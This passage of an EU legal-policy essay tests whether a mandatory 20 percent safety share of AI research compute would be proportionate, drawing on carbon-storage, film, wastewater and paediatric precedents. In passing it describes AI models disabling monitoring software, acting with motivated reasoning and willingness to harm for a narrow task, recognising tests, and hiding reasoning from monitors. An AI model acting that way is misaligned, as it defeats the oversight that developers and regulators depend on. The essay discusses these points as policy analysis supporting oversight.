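The producers and the Commission disagree about how hard the duty is to meet, partly because they disagree about what it requires. According to the European Commission's *Progress towards reaching the Union-wide target for CO2 injection capacity* (2026), by the end of 2030 a producer must show a storage permit that allows it to inject its required amount for at least five years, and must show that the capacity is on the market. One storage agreement with a factory can be enough to meet the second requirement.

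Bellona concludes that a site need not be ready to inject anything by the deadline, which makes the duty much lighter. Several of the companies in the litigation commissioned a forecast from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that assumed fully working sites. Bellona thinks this assumption alone lengthened the forecast timeline for each project by as much as three and a half years.

The Act defines injection capacity as the amount that can be injected in an "operational" storage site, and the Commission's interpretation does not bind the courts. If judges took "operational" literally, the producers would have a much stronger complaint about the deadline. Under the Commission's reading, however, the EU could meet its target through permits and contracts while injecting far less than 50 million tonnes.

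Member states can also ask for more time if storage, transport and demand develop too unevenly. The Commission must assess this by the end of 2028. IOGP Europe's *Successful CCS deployment requires amending the Net-Zero Industry Act Regulation (NZIA)* (2026), a position paper from the oil and gas producers' association, objects that companies cannot start this procedure themselves, although they would pay the penalties.

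### The fifteen court cases

In October 2025, 12 producers or groups of producers, together responsible for more than 65 percent of the target, brought 15 actions against the Commission in the General Court. Carbon Pulse's *Brussels presses oil and gas majors to move faster on CO2* (2026) counts 19 companies, probably because several subsidiaries sued jointly. The duty still applies while the cases are pending, as Ardiff and Udd Sundvor note in a commentary for the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics.

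Most of the published analysis comes from people with a stake in the result. Ardiff and Udd Sundvor work for Carbon Balance Initiative, which wrote a brief supporting the duty together with Bellona's European office. IOGP Europe, which represents many of the producers, supported the duty in a 2023 letter, calling it crucial for unlocking storage, but now calls it an impossible obligation. The producers' arguments are public mainly as short official notices, so they are harder to examine than the supporters' replies.

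By Bellona's count, all 12 applicants argue that the duty is disproportionate, and 11 argue that it violates their freedom to conduct a business. Ten say the deadline is impossible to meet, and ten claim unequal treatment, for instance because coal producers have no such duty. Six object to the lack of an impact assessment.

The most important plea for a safety share concerns the legal basis, because the Net-Zero Industry Act rests on Article 114 TFEU, the article that a safety share would probably need. Two ExxonMobil subsidiaries argue that Article 114 does not support the storage duty and that the EU has exceeded its powers, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *ExxonMobil Producing Netherlands and Mobil Erdgas-Erdöl v Commission* (2025). (Bellona's brief leaves ExxonMobil out of its list of companies making the Article 114 argument.)

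Bellona replies that one of the Act's stated aims is to establish an EU market for carbon storage services, and that separate national approaches could slow or distort it. The producers can answer that making companies create a new supply neither removes a trade barrier nor evens out competition. Supporters have a fairly good response, because companies sell storage across borders and most planned sites are around the North Sea, far from many of the factories that will need them.

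If the Court upholds the storage duty because it creates a traded service, the ruling would only slightly help the case for a minimum safety share, because developers mostly do not sell their safety research. If the Court holds that Article 114 cannot support compulsory investment at all, a company-wide safety share based on the same article would be very hard to defend.

The plea on business freedom is closer to what an AI developer would argue. RockRose, a Dutch gas producer, relies on Article 16 of the Charter and on property, legal certainty and equal treatment (Official Journal of the European Union, *RockRose (NL) CS1 v Commission*, 2025). Bellona answers that even a large cost does not by itself violate business freedom, and that the courts intervene only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate. It adds that the duty draws on skills the producers already have, and that several had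 announced plans for carbon storage anyway.

AI developers likewise have the models and expertise for safety research, and most already do some. They would also keep the results, whereas an oil company may have to pay for a storage site that never finds enough customers, a danger IOGP Europe stresses. In that respect the storage duty seems harsher, though a safety share would affect more of a company's daily work. *Amicus Curiae Obligated entities under Art. 23 NZIA v. Commission* (2026), by Bellona Europa and the Carbon Balance Initiative, concentrates on how the duty and the storage market work and does not discuss the business freedom plea.

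The Commission admits that it did not carry out an impact assessment. It cited urgency after the 2022 energy crisis and the large American subsidies for clean technology. It set out its evidence in a staff working document in 2023, so Parliament and the Council had some evidence before they adopted the Act a year later. That may be enough, since the courts require the legislature to have sufficient information but not in any particular form. The quality of the evidence still matters, and an explanation of why storage is scarce does not necessarily show that these 44 companies can provide 50 million tonnes by 2030. The evidence for a law that required 20 percent for safety research would have a similar gap if it showed only that safety research was underfunded.

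Another plea bears on how a safety share could be drafted. Some producers argue that the Commission's delegated regulation decided matters that belonged in the Act. The supporters' answer is convincing on most points, because the Act itself fixes the target, the companies' line of business, the reference period and the rule for dividing the total. The most likely weak point is the exemption threshold, which the Act left to the Commission. A safety law that fixed the percentage but let the Commission choose which research compute to count would leave much more for the Commission to decide.

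Several producers also argue that basing their burden on oil and gas they produced lawfully before the Act existed is retroactive. Norway's government raised the same concern about the proposal, according to Thommessen. Bellona relies on earlier judgments that let the legislature use past figures to allocate future duties. This reasoning seems sound, because the Act uses past output only to divide the work and doesn't penalise anyone for it. A safety research minimum set as a percentage of each year's research compute would avoid the dispute.

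The possible remedies are more limited than the pleas suggest. If the General Court annulled the Commission's decision or delegated regulation, the Commission would have to recalculate the contributions. If the court found Article 23 itself invalid, the ruling would exempt only the companies that sued. But those companies must provide about two thirds of the capacity, so the target would hardly be workable without them.

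### Slow progress and a request for arbitration

The Commission's report of May 2026 shows that a binding duty can produce little for years. All 44 companies had submitted the plans due in June 2025, but only 16 had confirmed their assigned amounts. Twenty-five had described how and when they would provide the capacity, and 19 intended to meet at least part of the duty through agreements with other companies.

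The storage sites named in the plans could store at most 29 million tonnes a year, or 58 percent of the target. Five companies listed sites outside the EU, which do not count. By March 2026, three sites with an estimated capacity of 3.54 million tonnes had permits, and seven more with 15.6 million tonnes had applied for them. The Commission nevertheless considers the target realistic, but thinks it is too early to say whether there will be enough sites.

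Wood Mackenzie's first study expected 32.5 million tonnes by 2030, while Article 23 Watch, a project of Bellona and two other groups that support the duty, expects about 43 million. Hydrocarbon Engineering reports that a second Wood Mackenzie study, for the same four companies as the first, found less than 6 percent of the target capacity working or under construction. That figure measures current progress rather than capacity expected by 2030, so it conflicts with the forecasts less than it seems to. Even the supporters' forecast falls short of the 50 million target unless existing projects expand.

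Since June 2026 the companies have had to send the Commission yearly progress reports, which the Commission must publish. The Commission's own next report is due by June 2027. This delay is only a limited warning for a safety share, because a storage site needs exploration, permits, pipelines and customers, whereas a developer can assign chips to a different project within days. Checking whether that project was worth doing would be much harder.

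The 15 cases were still before the EU courts in June (de Briant, 2026, *Litigation to test EU's plan to build carbon-storage market*), and no judgment appears to have followed. Most recently, ExxonMobil companies in Belgium, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom notified the EU of a dispute under the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1990s agreement that lets investors take governments to arbitration. The Commission told Inside Climate News that it was confident its measures complied with the treaty (*ExxonMobil Uses Corporate Arbitration System to Challenge Climate Solution It Promotes*).

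After a three-month negotiating period, ExxonMobil asked for arbitration. *ExxonMobil tar strid mot EU:s koldioxidkrav* (Colliander, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 12 November that the company also wants the tribunal to suspend the storage duty temporarily. In a memo to national governments seen by the newspaper, the Commission said it was preparing its reply. ExxonMobil says it wants the rules changed, not abolished, because nobody can meet the deadlines.

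The EU has left the treaty but remains bound by it for existing investments until 2045, according to Energi og Klima's *ExxonMobil går til sak mot EUs krav om karbonlagring*. AI developers could not use the treaty to challenge a safety share, because it protects only energy investments. Unless another investment treaty covered them, they would have to go through the EU courts, or through national courts that refer questions to the EU courts.

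### Five percent of revenue for films

Spain's rules for broadcasters are more like a safety share than the storage duty is, because they set a percentage of revenue. Spain required television companies to spend 5 percent of the previous year's operating revenue on financing European cinema and television films in advance. Three fifths of that had to go to works in Spanish, Catalan or another of Spain's official languages. A broadcaster with operating revenue of €400 million therefore had to invest €20 million, including €12 million in such works.

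UTECA, an association of commercial broadcasters, challenged the rules in the Spanish Supreme Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed them. The Court of Justice held in *UTECA* (2009) that it did. An EU directive on television let member states adopt stricter rules for their own broadcasters, and the Court saw nothing in the case file to suggest that the 5 percent duty itself restricted free movement between member states.

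The language requirement restricted free movement because it favoured film companies that worked in those languages, most of them in Spain. But the Court accepted the protection of a country's languages as a good reason. It also calculated that the requirement applied to three fifths of the 5 percent, or 3 percent of revenue, which did not seem excessive. The duty was not a state subsidy to film companies, because the money came from the broadcasters and did not pass through public hands.

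This ruling gives some support to the idea of a safety share. The Court did not object to a fixed percentage as such, and did not ask Spain to prove that 5 percent was better than 4 or 6. But the ruling does not settle the hardest questions. It concerned a national law, so the EU needed no legal basis for the duty, and the Charter was not yet binding, so the Court did not examine the broadcasters' freedom to conduct a business. A charge of 3 percent of revenue is also weak evidence about whether requiring 20 percent of research compute would be proportionate.

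Article 13 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as amended in 2018, lets member states require television and streaming companies to contribute financially to European works, through direct investment or payments to a national fund. Member states may also require contributions from companies based in another member state that target their audience, but these must be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and based only on revenue earned in the country that imposes them. If the company's home country also requires a contribution, that country must take account of what the other country charges. Companies with a low turnover or a small audience are normally exempt.

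France, for example, has used this power to require large subscription streaming services to invest at least 20 percent of their French revenue in European and French works. Rates differ widely between countries, and some countries have none. Supporters of a safety share cannot point to a similar divergence between national laws. Even with this divergence, the EU legislature coordinated the national duties but let each country choose its own percentage.

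The same directive also sets some percentages for the whole EU. On-demand services must fill at least 30 percent of their catalogues with European works, but this rule applies to their content rather than their spending. Article 17 is closer to a spending rule. It requires member states to ensure, "where practicable", that broadcasters reserve at least 10 percent of their broadcasting time or, if the member state chooses, their programming budget for European works by independent producers. The EU has had a rule of this kind since 1989, so a minimum share of a company's budget would not be new to EU law. But the rule is soft and concerns what broadcasters show the public, and the programmes they fund cross borders. A budget for unpublished safety experiments would lack that cross-border connection.

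### Making medicine and cosmetics producers pay for cleaner water

The EU's 2024 directive on urban wastewater uses a levy. Large treatment plants must gradually add a further cleaning stage by 2045 to remove traces of chemicals that ordinary treatment misses. From the end of 2028, producers of medicines and cosmetics must pay at least 80 percent of the cost of building and running this stage.

Producers will pay through organisations that collect the money and pass it on. Each producer's contribution depends on how much of the relevant substances it sells and how hazardous they are in wastewater. Suppose the extra treatment costs €100 million a year in one country and two producers have to cover €80 million of it. One sells 10 tonnes with a hazard weight of 1, and the other sells 5 tonnes with a weight of 4. Their weighted amounts are 10 and 20, so they would pay about €27 million and €53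 million. Producers don't have to pay for substances that they sell in small quantities or that break down quickly.

AI developers would face a similar incentive if their contributions to a safety fund rose with the risk of their models. But the wastewater scheme is easier to justify. First, engineers can measure which substances reach a treatment plant and what it costs to remove them. Second, the Treaties give the EU an express power over the environment and include the polluter-pays principle, so the legislature did not have to show that the charge improved the internal market. No equivalent Treaty article covers AI safety.

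The Commission attributed about 92 percent of the toxic load in the wastewater to medicines and cosmetics, and estimated that the extra treatment would cost roughly €1.2 billion a year. The affected industries dispute both figures. They expect the cost to be several times higher and object that they will also be paying for other industries' pollution.

In March 2025 Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the payment scheme, and companies and associations from both industries brought actions in the General Court. Unlike Poland, which is a member state, the companies face the usual obstacle to challenging a general law directly. No EU court appears to have ruled on whether the scheme is lawful. A judgment in Poland's case could show how precisely the EU must match a charge to the harm a company causes, which would matter more for a safety levy than for a minimum share.

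### Studies in children before a medicine can be sold

The Paediatric Regulation of 2006 is the only one of the four laws that compels companies to do research. Doctors used to give children many medicines that companies had tested only in adults, so they had to guess the dose. A company that wants to sell a new medicine must now agree with the European Medicines Agency on a plan for studying it in children. The plan sets out the studies, the age groups and the timetable. The application for authorisation is not valid without the results.

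The agency can postpone the required studies, for example until tests in adults have shown that the medicine is reasonably safe. It can also waive them if the disease occurs only in adults, if the medicine would probably be ineffective or unsafe in children, or if it offers them no significant benefit over existing treatments.

The regulation does not set how much a company must spend. A plan costs around €20 million on average, according to the Commission's ten-year review in 2017, but a company that completes the agreed studies for €5 million has still complied. It normally also gets a reward, usually six more months of protection from competing copies. For a medicine with sales of €1 billion a year, those six months cover up to €500 million of sales.

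The General Court interpreted the duty broadly in *Nycomed* (2011). Nycomed had developed a substance that makes the heart's blood supply visible in ultrasound scans, and wanted to sell it for diagnosing coronary artery disease in adults. It asked for a waiver because children do not get that disease. The agency refused because the scan detects poor blood flow to the heart, which children can also have. The court agreed that a company cannot escape the duty by describing its product's purpose narrowly. An AI developer presumably could not escape a similar duty by marketing a capable model as a writing assistant.

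This regulation is based on the Treaty article that is now Article 114, so it shows that the EU can use its internal market power to make private companies do research. That was fairly easy because medicines already needed authorisation before sale, and the studies concern the product the company wants to sell. The AI Act does not require such authorisation for general-purpose models. If it did, the EU could require the invented provider to find out why its model disables monitoring software before releasing the next version. The provider would have to do those 3 units of work, whatever its overall safety share.

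Under the regulation, tying research to products also left gaps. The 2017 review found more trials in children and many new medicines for them, but companies' plans for adult products largely determined which childhood diseases benefited. Some childhood cancers, which have no adult counterpart, got little attention. In 2023 the Commission proposed extending the duty to cases where a medicine for an adult disease could work against a different disease in children. Similarly, studies of faults in today's AI models may neglect dangers that no product yet presents, which is one reason to want a minimum share for safety research that isn't tied to particular products.

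### How close the four duties come

Spain's film rule is similar in form to a minimum share for safety research, and the Paediatric Regulation is similar in subject because it requires companies to do research. The storage duty is the best test of whether the EU may require companies to invest on this scale.

| Duty | Who must pay or build | How the law sets the amount | What the courts have held | Main difference from a safety share |
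| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety share of 20 percent (hypothetical) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Percentage of research compute | Nothing yet | |
| Carbon storage | 44 oil and gas producers | Part of 50 million tonnes a year, by output from 2020 to 2023 | 15 actions pending | Requires capacity, at whatever cost, for a service that others can buy |
| Film investment in Spain | Television companies | 5 percent of operating revenue | Compatible with EU law (*UTECA*, 2009) | National law, lower burden, and no ruling on business freedom |
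| Wastewater treatment | Producers of medicines and cosmetics | At least 80 percent of the extra cost, by quantity and hazard | Apparently no ruling on the scheme's lawfulness | Takes money for public plants and leaves the company's research alone |
| Studies in children | Companies seeking to sell a medicine | Named studies for each product, with no minimum spending | Waiver interpreted narrowly (*Nycomed*, 2011) | Depends on the product and ends when the studies are complete |

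## Testing a safety share for proportionality

The carbon storage cases may eventually show how EU courts treat large-scale compulsory investment. Until then, we have to rely on a hypothetical example. Suppose Parliament and the Council have found a secure Treaty basis and require every provider of a model with systemic risk to devote 20 percent of its research compute to safety, immediately and without exceptions. The hypothetical provider must then move 12 of its 100 units from capability research to safety research.

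A court would ask whether the law has a legitimate aim, whether it is suited to that aim, whether a milder rule would work as well, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit. Under the lenient review Amazon faced, a provider challenging the law would win only if the legislature's choice was plainly wrong. Under strict review, Parliament and the Council would have to produce evidence for each answer and explain why they rejected milder rules. EU courts would probably choose lenient review, but strict review would show where the law is weak.

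### What the floor is for

If the legislature described its aim as "more safety research", a court would probably look for the reason behind it, which is to reduce the systemic risks of AI models. If the court considered only the stated aim, the spending floor would pass almost automatically, because it requires the research.

The legislature's best argument is that developers admit they lack reliable safeguards. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the work of the Anthropic team that studies how models compute their answers. The team does not consider its tools for translating a model's internal activity into text reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, although they already support monitors that Anthropic uses in production.

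The simpler method of reading a model's answers and written reasoning may be becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

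The company could reply that imperfect tools do not make its models dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model's tendency to pursue goals its developer did not intend) is low, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour as a whole. But the report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make the reassuring test results less informative.

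This reply concerns the size of the risk and would not make the aim illegitimate, because preventing serious harm is a legitimate purpose under either standard of review. The legislature should still decide whether it mainly wants to make the models now on sale safer or to build knowledge for more capable ones, because a minimum share is much easier to defend for the second purpose.

### What developers spend now

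To be suitable, the minimum share only has to contribute to its aim. EU law also allows the institutions to act before science has settled how serious a risk is. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed on that principle, but added that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. The AI incidents of 2026 actually happened, so the risk is not hypothetical. A company challenging the rule would have a stronger argument if it disputed that devoting a set percentage of compute to safety research lowers the risk.

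A proportionality test could start with the lack of a baseline for current safety spending. The only official figure from a leading developer appears to be Anthropic's 6 percent, and EconoTimes notes that it covers 13 to 20 July 2026. On that evidence, a legislature that set a 20 percent minimum would know only how far it exceeded one company's figure for one week.

Counting publications is a poor substitute for measuring spending. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had a language model judge from the titles which ones concerned safety. The safety share seemed to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. Readers soon pointed out that the count missed many safety posts that Anthropic publishes on a separate site. They also noted that leading developers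 keep most of their work on model capabilities secret, so a count of publications exaggerates the safety share by an unknown amount. Finke had warned that the link between what he measured and what he wanted to know was dubious.

Parliament and the Council could argue that they do not need to know what every company spends on safety research to see that developers lack reliable safeguards. That would probably satisfy a lenient court, but a strict one would ask why the Commission had not first used its power to request the spending figures.

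### Does more research compute reduce risk?

Focused safety research can produce results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to develop an automated method for finding ways around the filters that stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The method had to at least match the combined efforts of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws). Anthropic admitted that research progress was hard to predict and gave itself until January 2027. It reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing its system with bounties held between April and September.

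This example is better evidence for research on a defined problem than for a spending floor. Anthropic had a specific goal, a technical plan and a way to tell whether it had succeeded, and it judged the result itself.

Other research has disappointed the people who did it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once believed that reading models' internal states was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he rejects that view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and other colleagues explain that their team gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now works on problems where it can measure progress. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. If a floor had doubled both teams' compute in 2023, much of the extra might have gone into work they later abandoned. But they learned that the approach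 was unpromising only by trying it.

Some failures also have little to do with research. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's July incidents partly to operational security, because a misconfigured test environment gave its models internet access. Better research would not have corrected that setting. Anthropic also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in documents about earlier models but had not removed them, and the legislature could fairly present this as evidence of too little effort.

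Gan offers the only figures for how much extra safety compute might reduce risk. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early lowers the chance to 51 percent. If the initial chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. But Gan assumes that safety compute produces knowledge that reduces the danger, and the company would dispute this. He presents the results as a conditional scenario built from judgments about risk. A court could use them to understand the legislature's reasoning, but not as proof that the reasoning is right.

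The floor also does not guarantee more safety research. In an example from Dean and Larsen, a developer starts with 64 percent of all its compute in capability research and 4 percent in other research, and ends with 19 and 11 percent. The non-capability share of research compute rises from about 6 percent to 37 percent, but the amount of such research less than triples. Most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers. Similarly, the invented provider could reach a 20 percent share by keeping its 8 units of safety research and cutting capability research from 92 units to 32. Few companies would want to do that, but a law meant to produce research results should set a minimum amount as well as a percentage.

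### Relabelling and research that serves both purposes

A developer can avoid the burden more easily by relabeling capability work as safety research. Dean and Larsen list this misclassification among the loopholes that worry them most. They think it can happen without deliberate deception, because employees under pressure to reach a number will count generously. Even with the 6 percent error they expect from thorough auditing, a provider with 100 units could report 20 units of safety research while doing only 14, so half of the required increase would exist only in its accounts.

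Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to escape it. They suggest that if their classification proves too hard to apply, regulators could stop treating narrow safety work as a separate category. That would make sense for a limit on capability research, since a regulator can count doubtful work as capability research, but a minimum safety share would still need that category.

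Whether a provider meets the minimum share can depend on whether the law counts monitoring as safety research. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the compute overhead of the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after it paused some training. Suppose the invented provider needed one unit of monitoring for every five units of capability research. Its 100 units would then be split into about 77 for capability research, 15 for monitoring and 8 for safety research. If the law counted monitoring, the provider would already be at 23 percent and could comply without doing any more safety research. Otherwise, it would need another 12 units of safety research to reach 20 percent, in addition to the monitoring it already does.

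Safety research clearly sometimes makes models more capable, though nobody appears to have measured how often. This matters for suitability because the floor could then bring about sooner the risks it is meant to reduce. Gan finds that, in his model, committing to a fixed safety share before knowing how well the research works has little downside unless the research also advances capability. Dean and Larsen would count any project that increases capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Their rule makes it harder to relabel capability work as safety research. However, training a model to follow instructions more reliably would not count as safety research, even though it may reduce risk more than a purely academic experiment would.

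A lenient court would probably accept that a spending floor is suitable, because it pushes companies toward more safety research, the need is well documented, and judges rarely demand proof that a safety measure will work perfectly. Under strict review, a floor would have a fair chance if it defined safety research narrowly and required independent audits. It would probably fail if providers could classify their own projects, since the companies most inclined to neglect safety could meet the requirement without doing more safety research.

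### Four milder ways to get safer models

A milder rule matters legally only if it would achieve the aim equally well, so the company has to show that the alternative it prefers would do so.

| Alternative | Burden on the provider | Likely effect on risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified disclosure | Logging and audits | Uncertain, because the provider may leave its share unchanged |
| Duty of adequate resources | Whatever its models' risks require | As good as a floor for known faults, if the regulator can judge what is adequate |
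| Outcome requirement | The cost of meeting a safety standard, and possibly a delayed release | Better than a floor where a reliable test exists |
| Pooled funding | Money, but little control over its own research | Possibly better for general research, weaker for work that needs access to the newest models |

Disclosure is by far the cheapest of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that regulators need verified figures to enforce nearly any limit on inputs to AI research, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored compute to break the rule. A minimum safety share would therefore need the same logs and audits as disclosure, so the EU could require disclosure first without wasting effort.

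Disclosure alone may not change much. Anthropic published its figures and said it would expect them to shift if developers coordinated to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock market filing that it will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also warns in the filing that its business will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve its own AI. If a company spends too little on safety because of competition, publishing the low figure does not remove that competition. This is the legislature's best answer to the necessity objection, and it applies to every alternative that lets the company decide how much to spend.

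Under a duty of adequate resources, the AI Office could challenge the amount a company chooses. The provider whose model disables monitoring software would have to supply the 3 units that its own engineers estimated, at a cost of €150 million a year instead of €600 million, and use them on that problem. But engineers rarely supply such an estimate, so the AI Office might have to argue over every serious fault. Courts accept ease of administration as a reason for simple rules, as they did in Amazon's case, and that favours the fixed percentage.

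An outcome requirement would specify what the provider must achieve and let the provider decide what to spend. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something similar on a voluntary basis, with companies not passing certain capability limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but criticises one that Pachocki suggested, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This measure does not account for the second stage, in which models learn to write code or solve scientific problems. Companies could also game it, and a limit based on it would push them to do more of their training in the second stage.

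Measuring safety is harder still. The company can cite Anthropic's red-teaming goal as an outcome that someone could check, but nobody has an equally good test for whether a model is hiding its intentions. An outcome requirement is also not always the milder rule. Developers of safer models would prefer it, but a provider whose model was too dangerous to pass the test would have to keep it off the market, perhaps for a year. That provider might well prefer a floor, because it could spend its 20 units and release the model anyway.

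Pooled funding addresses a different problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that exploratory safety research has high initial costs and benefits that spill over to others, and suggests that companies therefore do too little of it. A company that discovers a better way to monitor models pays for the discovery, while its competitors can use the published method for free. The usual remedy is public research funding. If five providers need the same basic study, a common fund can pay for it once, whereas a spending floor might lead each of them to do it privately.

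The money could come from a levy or from taxpayers, and taxpayer funding would remove almost all of the burden on companies. Under ARI's proposed tax credit, which would require companies to publish the research, the invented provider would get back €150 million of a €600 million increase in the first year, and nothing in the second if its spending stayed the same. That probably would not persuade a company that feared losing its lead to spend more. A public fund would not rely on the company's willingness, but outside researchers would need access to the newest models to study the most urgent faults.

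To make the models now on sale safer, the EU could require developers to deal with specific faults, backed by tests where they exist and a requirement for adequate resources where they do not. This would work at least as well as a minimum share and usually cost less. To build general safety knowledge, pooled funding with guaranteed access to models looks at least as good, although a levy large enough to pay for it might cost companies as much as the minimum share. The minimum share has an advantage for research that only developers can easily do and that no known fault yet requires, such as long experiments on unreleased models, because companies have the least reason to do this work voluntarily.

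Under lenient review, the floor should survive. The legislature could reasonably doubt that any alternative would work as well, and the judges would not replace its forecast with their own. Under strict review, a uniform 20 percent floor would be more likely to fail at the necessity step than at any other. The judges would ask why a company that had no serious faults and already contributed to general research still had to devote a fifth of its research compute to safety. They would also ask why the EU had not tried verified disclosure and a risk-based duty first. The EU would have a good answer if it had two years of figures showing that providers had ignored both.

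### Twelve units for three different companies

The minimum share would require the hypothetical provider to redirect compute worth €600 million a year to safety research. The company would progress more slowly, but the €600 million would not all be lost, because the company would keep the results and safer models may sell better.

Gan's model allows a rough estimate of the slowdown. In his scenario, halving the compute for capability research slows progress to about 71 percent of its former pace (one divided by the square root of two), because additional experiments have diminishing returns. Cutting capability research from 92 units to 80 would slow progress by only about 7 percent. The developer in the scenario needs 18 months to reach the most advanced capabilities Gan considers, with research capacity doubling every 12 months. The same cut would delay the developer by about 24 days.

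A delay of 24 days could still decide which company releases a new model first. But if competitors have to meet the same floor, most of them will be delayed too, so the provider will lose less ground than if it alone were delayed. The companies with the smallest safety shares would lose the most ground, which seems fair if they neglected safety to save money, but not if their models needed less safety work.

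The amounts are much larger for the biggest developers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, or just under $40 billion a year at that rate. Gan cites one leading developer's accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went on something other than serving paying customers. If Anthropic spent 70 percent of its $40 billion on research, raising its safety share from 6 to 20 percent would redirect about $3.9 billion a year.

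The company could afford it, since Mowshowitz puts its cash on hand at $131 billion. Courts normally care more about whether a company can bear a burden than about the burden's absolute size, so a minimum share would be hardest to challenge where the required spending is largest.

A minimum safety share might harm a small provider more than a large one, even if it redirected much less money. Suppose a small provider spends €50 million a year on research compute, 8 percent of it on safety. The AI Act's threshold does not exclude such a company, because it can afford training runs like the earlier example. Running 10,000 chips for 29 days takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost €14 million at an assumed price of €2 an hour. The provider has €46 million for capability research, enough for three such runs. A 20 percent floor would leave it €40 million, enough for two. Its capability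 budget would fall by 13 percent, but the number of large models it could train would fall by a third.

Logging and audits would add to the difference. If they cost every provider €3 million a year, they would take up 0.06 percent of the invented provider's research compute budget and 6 percent of the small provider's.

The strongest case against the floor would come from a provider with safer models that can deal with all its systemic risks using 2 units out of 100. The floor would make it move another 18 units, worth €900 million a year, to safety research. A less careful competitor with a larger safety team would have to move less. The public would gain little from further work on the safer provider's own models. The legislature could reply that the provider can study general problems and share the results, and that a company's confidence in its own models is a weak basis for an exception.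 Both points are reasonable, but neither would justify requiring the safest company to move the most.

Against this burden, the benefit could be large even if it is uncertain. If a serious AI accident would cost €1 trillion, the invented provider's €600 million would be worth spending even if it reduced the yearly probability of the accident by only 0.06 percentage points. Nobody can show whether 12 units would have that effect. Under lenient review, a court would leave such judgments to Parliament and the Council, so the floor would probably pass here too. A strict court might accept the burden for large providers with serious unsolved risks and reject it for the small provider and the safe one.

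### Design features that would help

Most of these problems come from applying the same percentage to every developer at once. Five changes would make the minimum share easier to defend, and some would also make it more useful.

A second threshold based on research spending would protect small providers. To avoid a jump at the threshold, the law could exempt the first €500 million of research compute and apply the 20 percent to the rest. The small provider would owe nothing, and a company that spent €600 million would owe €20 million. The invented provider would owe €900 million, or 18 units, and would have to move 10 units instead of 12. In recital 6 to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council already recognise that small and medium-sized companies, and those that have just outgrown that category, need proportionate treatment.

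A phase-in would help even more because developers' compute is growing fast. For example, the minimum share might rise from 8 to 20 percent in four equal yearly steps while the hypothetical provider's research compute doubles every year.

| Year | Research compute | Floor | Safety research | Capability research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100 units | 8% | 8 units | 92 units |
| 1 | 200 units | 11% | 22 units | 178 units |
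| 2 | 400 units | 14% | 56 units | 344 units |
| 3 | 800 units | 17% | 136 units | 664 units |
| 4 | 1,600 units | 20% | 320 units | 1,280 units |

Capability research would never have to shrink, though it might grow more slowly than it otherwise would. But safety research would have to grow fortyfold in four years, and the company could reasonably ask whether anyone knew how to use that much compute well. A law could therefore let the AI Office delay the next increase if independent experts found too few worthwhile projects.

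Credit for joint or external research would let a provider meet part of its duty by joining shared projects or giving compute to universities and nonprofits. The safe provider could then spend its surplus on safety problems outside the company, and the small provider could join a larger project without training a big model for the purpose. Dean and Larsen list compute outside the company as another loophole, so the credit should cover only work that auditors can log and the provider does not control. The results should be public unless publication would help attackers.

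An exemption procedure would address the complaint that a careful company cannot show that 2 units are enough. The company could apply for a lower percentage with evidence from independent evaluators. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which suggests that this is feasible. The exemption should end when the company releases a substantially more capable model, since evidence about the old model may no longer apply. The criteria would also have to be precise, or the procedure would become a private negotiation over each company's percentage.

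Finally, the law should have an early review date. ARI's proposed tax credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it, which gives companies time to plan. Ten years is too long for a compulsory share. If Anthropic's compute spending kept quadrupling every year, it would be 16 times as high after two years, and research priorities can change within a year. The legislature could require a review after two years and let the floor expire after four unless Parliament and the Council renewed it. The review should examine what the research had achieved, because spending percentages would be weak evidence about risk.

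With these features, the floor would probably pass lenient review comfortably and have a realistic chance under strict review. But a law with an allowance, credits and exemptions comes close to a duty of adequate resources with 20 percent as the starting point, and it would lose some of the simplicity that justified a fixed number. Supporters may have to accept this, since the simplest version is the worst for safe providers.

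### Recital 14 as a model

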